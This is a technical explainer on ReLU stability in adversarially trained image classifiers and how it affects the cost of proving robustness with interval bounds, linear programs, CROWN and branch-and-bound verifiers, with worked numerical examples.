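# ReLU stability in adversarially trained networks and its relation to provable robustness

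## Robust classifiers, attacks and proofs

A ReLU is a common kind of unit in a neural network. It is on when it receives a positive number, which it passes on unchanged, and off when it receives a negative number, which it replaces with zero. A ReLU is stable around an input to the network if it stays on, or stays off, for every small change to that input within a set limit. Stability can make it easier to prove that a classifier gives the same answer under all such changes, because each unit that can switch may add a case to the proof. Most of the work concerns image classifiers trained to withstand deliberate attack.

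Without adversarial training, image classifiers are easy to fool. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained a small network that read 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly. Its accuracy fell to 6.4% under a one-step attack that could shift each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. An adversarial example is an altered input that stays close to the original but gets the wrong label.

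### Networks, margins and perturbation sets

A ReLU network alternates two operations. Write $z_0 = x$ for the input, and let $W_i$ and $b_i$ be the weights and biases of layer $i$. A network with $L$ layers of weights computes

$$\hat z_i = z_{i-1}W_i + b_i \quad (i = 1,\dots,L), \qquad z_i = \max(\hat z_i, 0) \quad (i = 1,\dots,L-1).$$

This notation follows *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018), except for the numbering of layers. The number $\hat z_{ij}$ is the pre-activation of unit $j$ in layer $i$, which is the unit's input to the ReLU. The last layer has no ReLU. Its outputs $f(x) = \hat z_L$ are the logits, one score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. Convolutional layers fit the same formula because each is equivalent to a fully connected layer whose weight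 matrix is mostly zeros and repeated values.

Suppose the true class is $y$. The margin is the gap between its logit and that of its nearest rival:

$$m(x) = f(x)_y - \max_{c \neq y} f(x)_c .$$

If an image of a 7 gets a logit of 4.1 for "7", 3.6 for "1", and lower logits for every other class, the margin is 0.5. A negative margin means the classifier got the image wrong.

The perturbation set $\mathrm{Adv}(x)$ contains all the altered versions of $x$ that count. In nearly all of this literature it is an ℓ∞ ball: every input $x'$ with $|x'_j - x_j| \le \epsilon$ in each coordinate $j$. All pixels may change at once, each by at most ε. The network is robust at $x$ if the margin stays positive over the whole set,

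$$\min_{x' \in \mathrm{Adv}(x)} m(x') > 0 .$$

Most experiments use one of two image datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels in greyscale, so an input is 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels in colour, or 3,072 numbers. Both are old and small by present standards, but verification researchers still use them. *Veriphi* (2026), a study of verification guided by attacks, is one example. ε is usually between 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST and either 2/255 or 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which is two or eight of the 255 steps in a pixel's brightness.

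The ℓ∞ ball is a convenient approximation of the set of images that look the same to a person, and Mądry and colleagues noted that better notions of similarity were still needed. The approximation fails when ε is large, because above 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey. Even for small ε, the ball contains too many points to check one by one. Around an MNIST image, it is a box with $2^{784}$ corners, about $10^{236}$, and the worst point need not be a corner.

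### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the average loss small, where the loss $L$ measures how badly the network does on a labelled example. Adversarial training puts the worst altered version of each example in its place. With θ for all the weights and biases together, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in \mathrm{Adv}(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \right].$$

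The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training against that attack. For the inner part, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in the perturbation set and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left( x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y) \right).$$

Each PGD step moves every pixel a fixed distance α in the direction that raises the loss, then applies Π, which brings any pixel more than ε from its original value back to that limit. For MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, and for CIFAR-10 seven steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255. Training then updates the weights with an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem would justify this update if the loss were smooth and PGD found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network, but the training loss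 still fell steadily.

The loss at the point $x'$ that PGD finds is at most the maximum over the set, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no gradient-based attack would find a much higher loss, but granted that isolated higher peaks might exist, which would make the bound looser.

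Exact computation later showed that PGD misses some adversarial examples, occasionally many. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, examined a small MNIST network trained for ε = 0.4. Its error rate on the test images was 39.22% under PGD, but the exact worst-case rate was 48.98%. PGD missed adversarial examples most often when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the perturbation set. The gap was far smaller at ε = 0.1, so the tightness of PGD's lower bound on the error depends on the network and on ε. Certified training instead minimises a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss, or an approximation to one.

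### What attacks and proofs measure

A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly over their whole perturbation sets. This number is usually out of reach, so researchers bracket it. Accuracy under PGD attack is the share of inputs on which PGD finds no error. It is an upper bound on the true figure, because PGD can overlook an adversarial example but cannot produce a false one. Provable accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier, a program that searches for proofs of robustness, proves robust within a time limit. That makes it a lower bound:

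$$\text{provable accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

A stronger attack can lower the upper bound on robust accuracy. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues scored 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD from a single start, but 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. Evaluations now commonly add AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes as widely considered the most reliable test. AutoAttack is stronger than plain PGD, but its result is still an upper bound.

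The lower bound depends on how fast the verifier is. A hypothetical test might use 100 images, a PGD attack, and a verifier that has two minutes per image to either prove robustness or find an adversarial example.

| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| The network misclassifies the unaltered image | 5 |
| PGD finds an adversarial example | 15 |
| PGD fails, but the verifier finds an adversarial example | 2 |
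| The verifier proves robustness | 50 |
| The verifier runs out of time | 28 |

Accuracy under attack is 80% and provable accuracy is 50%. The 30-point gap consists of 2 points from adversarial examples that PGD missed and 28 from timeouts, so the true robust accuracy is between 50% and 78%. If a month of computing showed that 25 of the 28 undecided images were robust and the other three were not, it would be 75%. A change in training that only made proofs faster could then raise provable accuracy by 25 points without making any more images robust.

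Xiao and colleagues ran an exact verifier on an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1, allowing up to an hour for each of the first 100 test images. The verifier proved 19 robust, found errors on four and timed out on 77, so true robust accuracy on those images could have been anything from 19% to 96%. The network's accuracy under PGD attack was about 95%, which is consistent with that range.

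Verifiers have improved greatly since then, and timeouts are now rarer but still occur. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) allowed 1,000 seconds per image, as did the organisers of a recent verification benchmark. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for the benchmark's six networks, all produced by certified training, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Between 1.3% and 14.3% of test images timed out, depending on the network.

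Verifier timeouts can make it unclear which of two networks is more robust. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, one network had a provable accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of images undecided. A wider version had 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided. If all the undecided images were robust, the figures would be 72.62% and 74.61%, so the wider network may be the more robust of the two despite its lower provable accuracy.

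Comparing the accuracy under attack of one set of networks with the provable accuracy of another is harder still. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten CIFAR-10 models whose accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255 runs from 43.21% to 70.69%. The better of the two competition networks at that ε has a provable accuracy of 35.49%. Because the two sets of networks were trained in different ways, the gap between these figures reflects both real differences in robustness and the difficulty of proof. Accuracy on unaltered images also differs. *VanillaBench* (2026) puts it at 82% to 94% for attack-resistant CIFAR-10 models, which is already lower than for comparable networks without adversarial training, while the two competition networks reach about 57%.

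### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A complete verifier works with the exact set of logits that the perturbation set can produce. Given enough time, it finds either a proof of robustness or an adversarial example, but in the worst case that time grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. An incomplete verifier replaces the exact set with a larger, simpler one. If the larger set contains no wrong answer, the input is robust. If it contains one, the result is inconclusive, because the wrong answer may lie outside the exact set. On small MNIST networks with ordinary training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best incomplete method guaranteed robustness over less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. A complete verifier with a time limit also leaves inputs undecided, but a longer limit will settle more of them.

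The leading tools now combine the two approaches. They compute quick bounds on a graphics processor and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are inconclusive. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues also ran a deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, which tries only an attack and then incomplete bounds. It proved 544 properties in the main track, against 1,982 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, although the comparison slightly favours the winner because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. A small caveat is that many verifiers' proofs assume exact real arithmetic. The deployed network rounds, so its output can differ from the proven result for inputs extremely close to a decision boundary.

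### One architecture, two costs of proof

Several of the early experiments use the same small convolutional network, which Tjeng and colleagues took from earlier work on certified training. It has a convolutional layer with 16 filters, another with 32, and then a fully connected layer of 100 units. Both convolutions move two pixels at a time, so each halves the width and height of its input. The network has 14 × 14 × 16 + 7 × 7 × 32 + 100 = 4,804 ReLUs on MNIST and 6,244 on CIFAR-10, whose images are larger.

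Tjeng and colleagues verified two copies of this network, both trained on MNIST, at ε = 0.1. One came from adversarial training with an added penalty on large weights, the other from certified training. Their error rates on test images under PGD attack were nearly equal, at 4.10% and 4.11%. Verification averaged 135.74 seconds per image for the adversarially trained copy and 3.52 seconds for the other. The verifier finished on every image for the certified-trained copy, giving an exact error of 4.38%. For the adversarially trained copy, it reached the 20-minute limit on some images, so the error is known only to lie between 4.21% and 7.21%.

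Robustness and ease of proof are therefore different properties, and training for one need not produce the other. The two copies have the same number of ReLUs, so the total cannot explain the difference here. Tjeng and colleagues pointed instead to the units that their verifier could not prove stable, and suggested a training penalty that would make more units stable. Xiao and colleagues built such a penalty and proposed that stability links how a network is trained to how quickly a verifier can handle it. This is plausible, but a training method that changes the number of stable units usually changes other things about the network too, so that number may not be what makes a classifier easy or hard to certify.

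## What it means for a ReLU to be stable

As $x'$ varies over the perturbation set of radius ε around an input $x$, the pre-activation $\hat z_{ij}(x')$ of a unit in a trained network varies between a minimum and a maximum. The unit is stably active if the minimum is at least zero, because it then passes on its pre-activation unchanged throughout the set. It is stably inactive if the maximum is at most zero, because its output is then always zero. Otherwise it is unstable, meaning that some inputs in the set switch it on and others switch it off. Xiao and colleagues define a stable unit as one whose pre-activation has the same sign at every $x'$ as at $x$. The two definitions differ only where the pre-activation is exactly zero, and there the unit outputs zero whether it is treated as on or off.

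Whether a ReLU is stable depends on the input and the radius ε of the ball around it. The same unit may be stably active around one image of a 7 and unstable around another, so published counts of unstable units are averages over test images at a stated ε. For a given input, raising ε can make a stable unit unstable but cannot make an unstable unit stable, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. Tjeng and colleagues varied the radius for three MNIST networks, and in each one the number of units they could not prove stable rose with the radius.

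*Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) applies the same definition to a much larger set, which for MNIST contains every possible image. A unit that is stable over that set behaves linearly on all valid inputs, so an engineer can remove it or merge it into the next layer without changing any output. Stability around a single image is not enough for this, because the unit may switch between active and inactive on other images.

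### The first layer

For a unit in the first layer, the exact range has a simple formula. Let $w$ be the unit's weights and $b$ its bias, and write a perturbed input as $x' = x + \delta$ with $|\delta_j| \le \epsilon$ for every $j$. Then

$$w \cdot x' + b = (w \cdot x + b) + \sum_j w_j \delta_j .$$

Each term $w_j\delta_j$ is at most $\epsilon|w_j|$. The coordinates of δ vary independently, so all the terms can reach their maxima at once, at $\delta_j = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_j)$. The opposite choice gives the minimum. The pre-activation therefore takes exactly the values in

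$$\left[\, w \cdot x + b - \epsilon\|w\|_1,\;\; w \cdot x + b + \epsilon\|w\|_1 \,\right], \qquad \|w\|_1 = \sum_j |w_j| ,$$

and the unit is stable exactly when

$$|w \cdot x + b| \ge \epsilon \|w\|_1 .$$

Suppose an image has three pixels, $x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.4)$, and a unit has weights $(2, -1, 1)$ and bias −0.6. Its pre-activation at $x$ is 0.6, and $\|w\|_1$ is 4. At ε = 0.1, the pre-activation ranges from 0.2 to 1.0, so the unit is stably active. At ε = 0.2, it ranges from −0.2 to 1.4, so the unit is unstable. The unit becomes unstable when ε exceeds 0.6/4 = 0.15.

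The formula omits the constraint that pixels must stay between 0 and 1. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, with value 0, and can only get brighter. Including the constraint shrinks the range and makes it lopsided, so a unit can fail the condition above and still be stable over the valid images. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier uses this smaller set of images. The calculation is just as easy over the smaller set, because each pixel still has its own independent interval.

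The inputs where $w \cdot x + b = 0$ form a hyperplane that separates the inputs where the unit is on from those where it is off. The distance from $x$ to this hyperplane, measured by the largest change to any one pixel, is $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|_1$. A first-layer unit is stable when its hyperplane misses the ball around $x$ or only touches it. For balls of other shapes, a different norm of $w$ replaces $\|w\|_1$, such as the Euclidean norm for a round ball.

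Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by the same positive number scales both sides of the condition equally and leaves the hyperplane where it was. Halving all the first-layer weights and biases therefore leaves the same units in that layer stable, so small weights alone do not make a unit stable. Shrinking $w$ while keeping $b$ fixed moves the hyperplane away from the data, and the sign of the pre-activation increasingly depends on the bias. A penalty on the weights but not the biases can therefore create stable units.

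### True and provable stability

Stability is harder to determine for units in deeper layers. Their pre-activations are piecewise linear functions of the input, so the boundary between on and off is a bent surface. Their inputs also depend on one another, since all of them are computed from the same image. Finding the exact range of a pre-activation means maximising and minimising $\hat z_{ij}$ over the perturbation set. Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) point out in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely.

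In practice, a verifier computes a lower bound $\hat l_{ij}$ and an upper bound $\hat u_{ij}$ that are guaranteed to enclose the true range but may be wider. A unit is provably stable if $\hat l_{ij} \ge 0$ or $\hat u_{ij} \le 0$. Valid bounds never make an unstable unit look stable, but loose bounds can straddle zero even when the unit is stable, so the number of units that fail this test is an upper bound on the number of unstable units. Xiao and colleagues restate their definition as the condition that the two bounds have the same sign, but this is equivalent to the original definition only when the bounds are exact.

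Proving that a unit is unstable is easier than proving that it is stable, because it takes only two allowed inputs that give its pre-activation opposite signs. A thorough search for such pairs would give a lower bound on the number of unstable units to go with the upper bound from stability proofs, much as attacks and proofs bound robust accuracy from opposite sides. The lower bound is of little use in verification, since verifiers must treat every unit that they cannot prove stable as one that may switch.

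### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest bounds come from interval arithmetic, which works out each layer's bounds from the previous layer's bounds alone. Let $W_i^+$ contain the positive entries of $W_i$ and $W_i^-$ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Then

$$\hat u_i = u_{i-1}W_i^+ + l_{i-1}W_i^- + b_i , \qquad \hat l_i = l_{i-1}W_i^+ + u_{i-1}W_i^- + b_i .$$

Here $l_{i-1}$ and $u_{i-1}$ bound the outputs of layer $i-1$. They are that layer's pre-activation bounds with negative values replaced by zero, or $x - \epsilon$ and $x + \epsilon$ when layer $i-1$ is the input. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network a few times.

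For the first layer, interval arithmetic gives the exact range derived above. From the second layer on, it treats the previous layer's outputs as if they could vary independently, which they cannot. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which interval arithmetic gives a second-layer unit an upper bound of 6, although reaching it would require one of the inputs to equal both 1 and −1.

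An example from Xiao and colleagues shows how this affects stability. A network takes a single input $z$ between 0 and 1, and two of its hidden units have pre-activations $z + 2$ and $-z + 2$. These range over [2, 3] and [1, 2], so both units are stably active. Suppose a unit in the next layer adds their outputs and subtracts 3.5. Interval arithmetic adds the lower ends and the upper ends separately, giving [−0.5, 1.5], which contains zero in its interior, so the unit fails the test. Yet its pre-activation is $(z+2) + (-z+2) - 3.5 = 0.5$ for every input, because the two occurrences of $z$ cancel.

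Xiao and colleagues' improved interval arithmetic recovers this cancellation. A provably active unit simply passes on its pre-activation, so the calculation can look straight through it to the layer before. Split $W_i$ into $W_{iA}$, which keeps the rows that belong to provably active units of layer $i-1$, and $W_{iN}$, which keeps the rest. Let $M = W_{i-1}W_{iA}$, the combined weights that lead from layer $i-2$ through the provably active units to layer $i$. The upper bound becomes

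$$\hat u_i = b_i + b_{i-1}W_{iA} + \left(u_{i-2}M^+ + l_{i-2}M^-\right) + \left(u_{i-1}W_{iN}^+ + l_{i-1}W_{iN}^-\right) ,$$

and the lower bound swaps $u$ and $l$. In the example $M$ is $1 - 1 = 0$, so $z$ disappears and both bounds equal 0.5. The same substitution can continue back through any number of layers. For a network of $d$ layers it needs on the order of $d^2$ extra multiplications of one matrix by another, which take more time and memory than the products of a matrix and a vector in the plain version. It also stops at the first unit that is not provably active, and for such units the bounds are as loose as before.

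### Linear programs

Tighter methods keep some of the link between an undecided unit's input and its output. Suppose a unit has bounds $l < 0 < u$. On a graph of its output $z$ against its pre-activation $\hat z$, the ReLU is a line with a bend at zero. The smallest convex region that contains it is the triangle

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \frac{u(\hat z - l)}{u - l} .$$

Replacing every undecided ReLU with its triangle turns the search for a unit's largest or smallest pre-activation into a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Provably stable units are still represented exactly. Constructing each triangle requires lower and upper bounds on its unit's pre-activation, so the method must go through the network layer by layer, solving two linear programs for every unit, one for each bound.

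The computation required grows quickly. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, computed such bounds for every hidden unit as part of experiments that took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) still describes the method as scaling badly to deep and large networks. Tjeng and colleagues saved time by starting with interval arithmetic and solving linear programs only for units whose intervals straddled zero, since a tighter bound doesn't help their verifier once a unit's sign is certain. On the small MNIST network from certified training, this cut the average time to set up the problem from 7.66 to 3.44 seconds per image.

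Linear programs are still not exact, because the triangle contains points that no ReLU can produce. For exact bounds, each undecided unit needs a variable that equals 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. This gives a mixed-integer program, whose solution time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables. If the solver stops early, it can still report a valid bound, though perhaps a loose one.

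Badilla and colleagues computed bounds with both linear and mixed-integer programs for 96 fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of one hour per bound. The two sets of bounds were mostly close. In the worst case, in a network with ten hidden layers, a linear-programming bound was twice the mixed-integer one, and the relative gap grew exponentially from layer to layer. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) computes bounds only with linear programs, on the grounds that solving mixed-integer programs quickly takes more effort than it saves later. Liao and colleagues solve a small mixed-integer program for each unit, which keeps the on-or-off variable for only a few carefully chosen earlier ReLUs and replaces the others with triangle relaxations.

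### Backward linear bounds

Most current verifiers avoid solving linear programs for every unit by using methods derived from CROWN. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which also starts from the triangle but keeps only one straight line above each undecided ReLU and one below. The upper line is the sloping top of the triangle. The lower line is $z \ge \alpha \hat z$, with a slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN sets α to 1 if $u \ge |l|$ and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

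To find an upper bound for a unit, CROWN writes the unit's pre-activation as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. It replaces each output that has a positive weight by its upper line and each output that has a negative weight by its lower line. The result is linear in the previous layer's pre-activations, which are weighted sums of the outputs one layer further back, so the step repeats until only the input remains. The bound then has the form $a \cdot x' + c$, and its maximum over the perturbation set is $a \cdot x + c + \epsilon\|a\|_1$, by the same argument as for a first-layer unit. The lower bound works the same way with the lines exchanged.

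With CROWN, terms can cancel even through unstable units. Let $z$ range over [−1, 1], let two hidden units have pre-activations $z$ and $-z$, and let the next unit's pre-activation be 1.5 minus the sum of their outputs. Both hidden units are unstable, so the improved interval arithmetic can't substitute through them and gives [−0.5, 1.5], the same as the plain version. For the lower bound, CROWN replaces the two outputs with their upper bounds, $(z+1)/2$ and $(1-z)/2$. These sum to 1, so the lower bound is 0.5 and the next unit is provably active.

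For $m$ layers of $n$ units, the computation takes on the order of $m^2n^3$ operations. Zhang and colleagues certified an image on networks with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. Solving the linear programs in full was orders of magnitude slower on the small networks where they could do it.

Salman and colleagues showed that CROWN and several similar methods are quick, approximate ways of solving the same linear program, so their bounds can be no tighter than the linear program's. A later variant, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes α to get closer to that limit. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) report that existing verifiers typically compute the bounds on hidden units once, for instance with α-CROWN, and keep them fixed during the later search. For one network with about 6,200 hidden units, recomputing them could take 10 seconds for each subproblem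 of the search.

The table compares the methods on three second-layer units, all of which are stably active. A is the unit based on Xiao and colleagues' example, B is the one just described, and C computes $0.6 - \max(z, 0) + \max(z - 0.5, 0)$ for $z$ in [−1, 1].

| Method | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | −0.4 to 1.1 |
| Improved interval arithmetic | 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | −0.4 to 1.1 |
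| CROWN | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −0.4 to 1.6 |
| Linear programs | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −0.15 to 0.85 |
| True range | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

For unit C, even the linear programs fail to prove stability. CROWN's upper bound of 1.6 is looser than the 1.1 from interval arithmetic. On real networks CROWN is usually tighter, but not for every unit. Both bounds are valid, so a verifier can keep the tighter one.

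### How much the cheaper methods overcount

Xiao and colleagues measured the effect on trained networks. Their control network for MNIST at ε = 0.1 uses the small convolutional architecture described earlier. They trained it adversarially, with a penalty on large weights, and then pruned very small weights and units that rarely switch. The table gives the average number of units per test image that each method could not prove stable.

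| Bounds | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier's own | 61.14 | 185.30 | 31.73 | 278.17 |
| Improved interval arithmetic | 61.14 | 185.96 | 43.40 | 290.50 |
| Interval arithmetic | 61.14 | 188.44 | 69.96 | 319.54 |

All three methods necessarily agree in the first layer. In the second, they differ by less than 2%. In the third, improved interval arithmetic overcounts undecided units by 36.8% relative to the verifier's bounds, and plain interval arithmetic by 120.5%. The totals differ by only 4% and 15%, because the third layer has only 100 units and most of the undecided ones are in the second. In a deeper network, a larger share of the units would be in layers where intervals are loose.

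The size of the error also depends on the network. In the third layer of the control network for ε = 0.3, plain interval arithmetic left 48.27 units undecided, only 18.5% more than the 40.74 left by the verifier's bounds. Xiao and colleagues used interval bounds during training, where speed matters most. Because these bounds overcount undecided units, the training penalty also applies to some units that are already stable.

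They label the verifier's own counts "exact", which is not quite right. The verifier, built by Tjeng and colleagues, computes its bounds with linear programs by default. Given enough time, it determines robustness exactly, because it then considers both states of every unit it could not prove stable. But its count of unstable units can be too high, because a unit like C in the example above would fail the linear-programming test despite being stable. The figure of 31.73 is therefore an upper bound on the true number, and the overcounts of 36.8% and 120.5% are, if anything, too low.

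The error is probably small, because Badilla and colleagues found linear-programming and mixed-integer bounds close together in shallow networks, and this network has only three hidden layers. But they trained their networks differently, and they measured the width of the bounds rather than how often zero falls in the gap between them. The linear-programming count is arguably the more useful number for predicting how long a verifier will take, since the verifier still assigns a binary variable to any stable unit it cannot prove stable.

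## What an unstable unit costs a verifier

Take a unit that a verifier cannot prove stable, with pre-activation $\hat z$, output $z$ and bounds $l < 0 < u$. In their mixed-integer program, Tjeng and colleagues encode $z = \max(\hat z, 0)$ with a binary variable $a$:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le ua, \qquad z \le \hat z - l(1-a), \qquad a \in \{0,1\}.$$

The variable $a$ determines whether the unit is off or on. If $a = 0$, the first and third constraints force $z = 0$, and the second then requires $\hat z \le 0$. The fourth has no effect, because $\hat z - l$ is never negative. If $a = 1$, the second and fourth constraints force $z = \hat z$, the first then requires $\hat z \ge 0$, and the third reduces to $z \le u$, which already holds.

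A provably stable unit needs no binary variable. Its constraint is $z = \hat z$ if $l \ge 0$ and $z = 0$ if $u \le 0$. Everything else in the problem is linear, including the layers' weights, the limits on each pixel, and the condition that some rival class scores at least as high as the true one. Any solution to the program is an adversarial example. If the program has no solution for any rival class, the network is robust at that input.

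### At most 2^U linear programs

Let $U$ be the number of units that the verifier cannot prove stable. Once it fixes each of these units as on or off, only linear constraints remain, and one linear program can determine whether that on-off pattern contains an adversarial example for a given rival class. There are $2^U$ patterns, so the verifier needs at most $2^U$ linear programs for each rival class. Making one more unit stable halves this limit, and making ten more stable divides it by 1,024.

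The worst-case limit rarely predicts how much work the solver does. In the certified-trained MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues verified at ε = 0.1, an average of 121 units per image were not provably stable. For an image with 121 such units, the limit is $2^{121}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{36}$. Their solver explored an average of 1.91 nodes per image, where a node is one linear program with some of the switches fixed, and it explored none for at least half of the images. After the bounds were computed, solving took an average of 0.08 seconds per image.

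Some of the $2^U$ patterns never occur, because no input produces them. More importantly, a verifier can check a large group of patterns with one calculation. If it fixes the states of $d$ unstable units and proves that the margin stays positive whatever the others do, it has verified $2^{U-d}$ patterns. Such a proof needs a bound that holds when most of the unstable units are not yet fixed.

### The triangle relaxation

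To get that bound, the verifier lets each open switch $a$ take any value from 0 to 1. For a given $\hat z$, the output $z$ is then at most the smaller of $ua$ and $\hat z - l(1-a)$. The first increases with $a$ and the second decreases, so the highest output comes where they are equal, at $a = (\hat z - l)/(u - l)$. There $z = u(\hat z - l)/(u - l)$, which is the top edge of the triangle that linear-programming bounds use, so relaxing the switches gives the same triangle.

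The triangle has corners at $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. Its base has length $|l|$ and its height is $u$, so its area is $u|l|/2$. The top edge is furthest above the ReLU at $\hat z = 0$, where the gap is

$$\frac{-ul}{u-l} = \frac{1}{1/u + 1/|l|} .$$

| Lower bound $l$ | Upper bound $u$ | Area | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.01 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0099 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

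Each of the three units adds one to $U$ and doubles the number of patterns, but the first can overstate its output by 50 times as much as the second. The last two have equal areas but very different gaps, so the choice of measure matters. The gap is less than the smaller of $|l|$ and $u$, and at least half of it. A unit whose range barely crosses zero therefore loosens the bound very little, however wide the range is.

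Several earlier verifiers ignored this and replaced $l$ and $u$ with $-M$ and $M$, where $M$ is the larger of $|l|$ and $u$. The gap at zero then becomes $M/2$, which is 0.5 for both of the first two units in the table. When Tjeng and colleagues made this change in their verifier, the average search grew from 1.91 to 1,279 nodes and the average solving time from 0.08 to 133 seconds. Part of the increase probably came from additional undecided units, since looser triangles in one layer loosen the bounds in the next.

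How much a gap loosens the final bound also depends on the weights between the unit and the logits. A score called BaBSR, which verifiers use to choose the next unit to split, multiplies the gap by an estimate of the unit's influence on the final bound. Zhou and colleagues used it to choose 20 units per layer whose bounds their verifier would tighten during the search. On a benchmark of Tiny ImageNet photographs, the search then took an average of 342 subproblems per image, compared with 365 when units were ranked by $u - l$, 370 when they were ranked by $u|l|$, and 381 when they were picked at random. The ordering is as expected, though the differences are modest.

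### Branch and bound with three unstable units

Consider a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1, and three hidden units with pre-activations

$$\hat z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad \hat z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad \hat z_3 = x_1 .$$

The first two range over [−2, 2] and the third over [−1, 1], so all three units are unstable. Let the margin over the only rival class be

$$m = 2.25 - 2z_1 - z_2 + 3z_3 .$$

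Its true minimum is 0.25, at $x = (0, 1)$, so the network is robust. Checking every pattern would take eight linear programs, but branch and bound takes five.

| Units fixed so far | Lower bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.25 | Split unit 1 |
| Unit 1 off | 0.75 | Discard |
| Unit 1 on | −0.25 | Split unit 2 |
| Unit 1 on, unit 2 off | 0.25 | Discard |
| Unit 1 on, unit 2 on | 1.25 | Discard |

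With no units fixed, the worst point in the relaxed problem is also $x = (0, 1)$. The triangles allow $z_1 = 1.5$ and $z_2 = 0.5$ there, although the true outputs are 1 and 0. Each output is 0.5 too high, and the margin subtracts $z_1$ twice and $z_2$ once, so the bound is 1.5 too low. The verifier cannot yet determine whether the negative bound reflects a real adversarial example or only the relaxation.

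Unit 1 contributes most of the error, so the verifier splits it. When unit 1 is off, the verifier adds the constraint $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ and sets $z_1 = 0$. The bound rises to 0.75, which proves this case without splitting units 2 and 3. When unit 1 is on, the verifier sets $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$. The remaining error in $z_2$ leaves the bound at −0.25, so this case needs another split.

Splitting unit 2 finishes the proof. If both units are on, then $x_1 \ge -x_2$ and $x_1 \ge x_2$, so $x_1$ cannot be negative and unit 3 is stably active. If unit 2 is off, unit 3 can still switch, but relaxing it does not loosen the bound. The margin includes the term $+3z_3$, so it is smallest when $z_3$ is as small as possible, and the lower edges of the triangle coincide with the ReLU. Relaxing an unstable unit can therefore lose no precision if the proof needs only a lower bound on the unit's output.

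A search also ends as soon as it finds a real adversarial example, and it discards any case whose constraints contradict each other. Robust inputs tend to need longer searches because the verifier has to rule out adversarial examples in every case. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound method within α,β-CROWN, proofs for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network took an average of 12,621 subproblems. Full enumeration would reach that number with only 14 unstable units.

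### Units that become stable during the search

Unit 3 in the example became stable after two splits because they had narrowed the set of inputs the verifier was considering. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriStable, a verifier that deliberately looks for units that become stable this way. It extends NeuralSAT, which searches through on-off patterns with techniques from Boolean satisfiability solvers.

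At selected points in the search, VeriStable builds the mixed-integer encoding with the switches fixed so far. It ranks the undecided units by how close either bound is to zero and uses an optimisation solver to tighten the bounds of the top 64, starting with the bound nearer to zero. If that bound reaches zero, the unit is stable in this branch, though perhaps not in others, and the search does not need to split it there.

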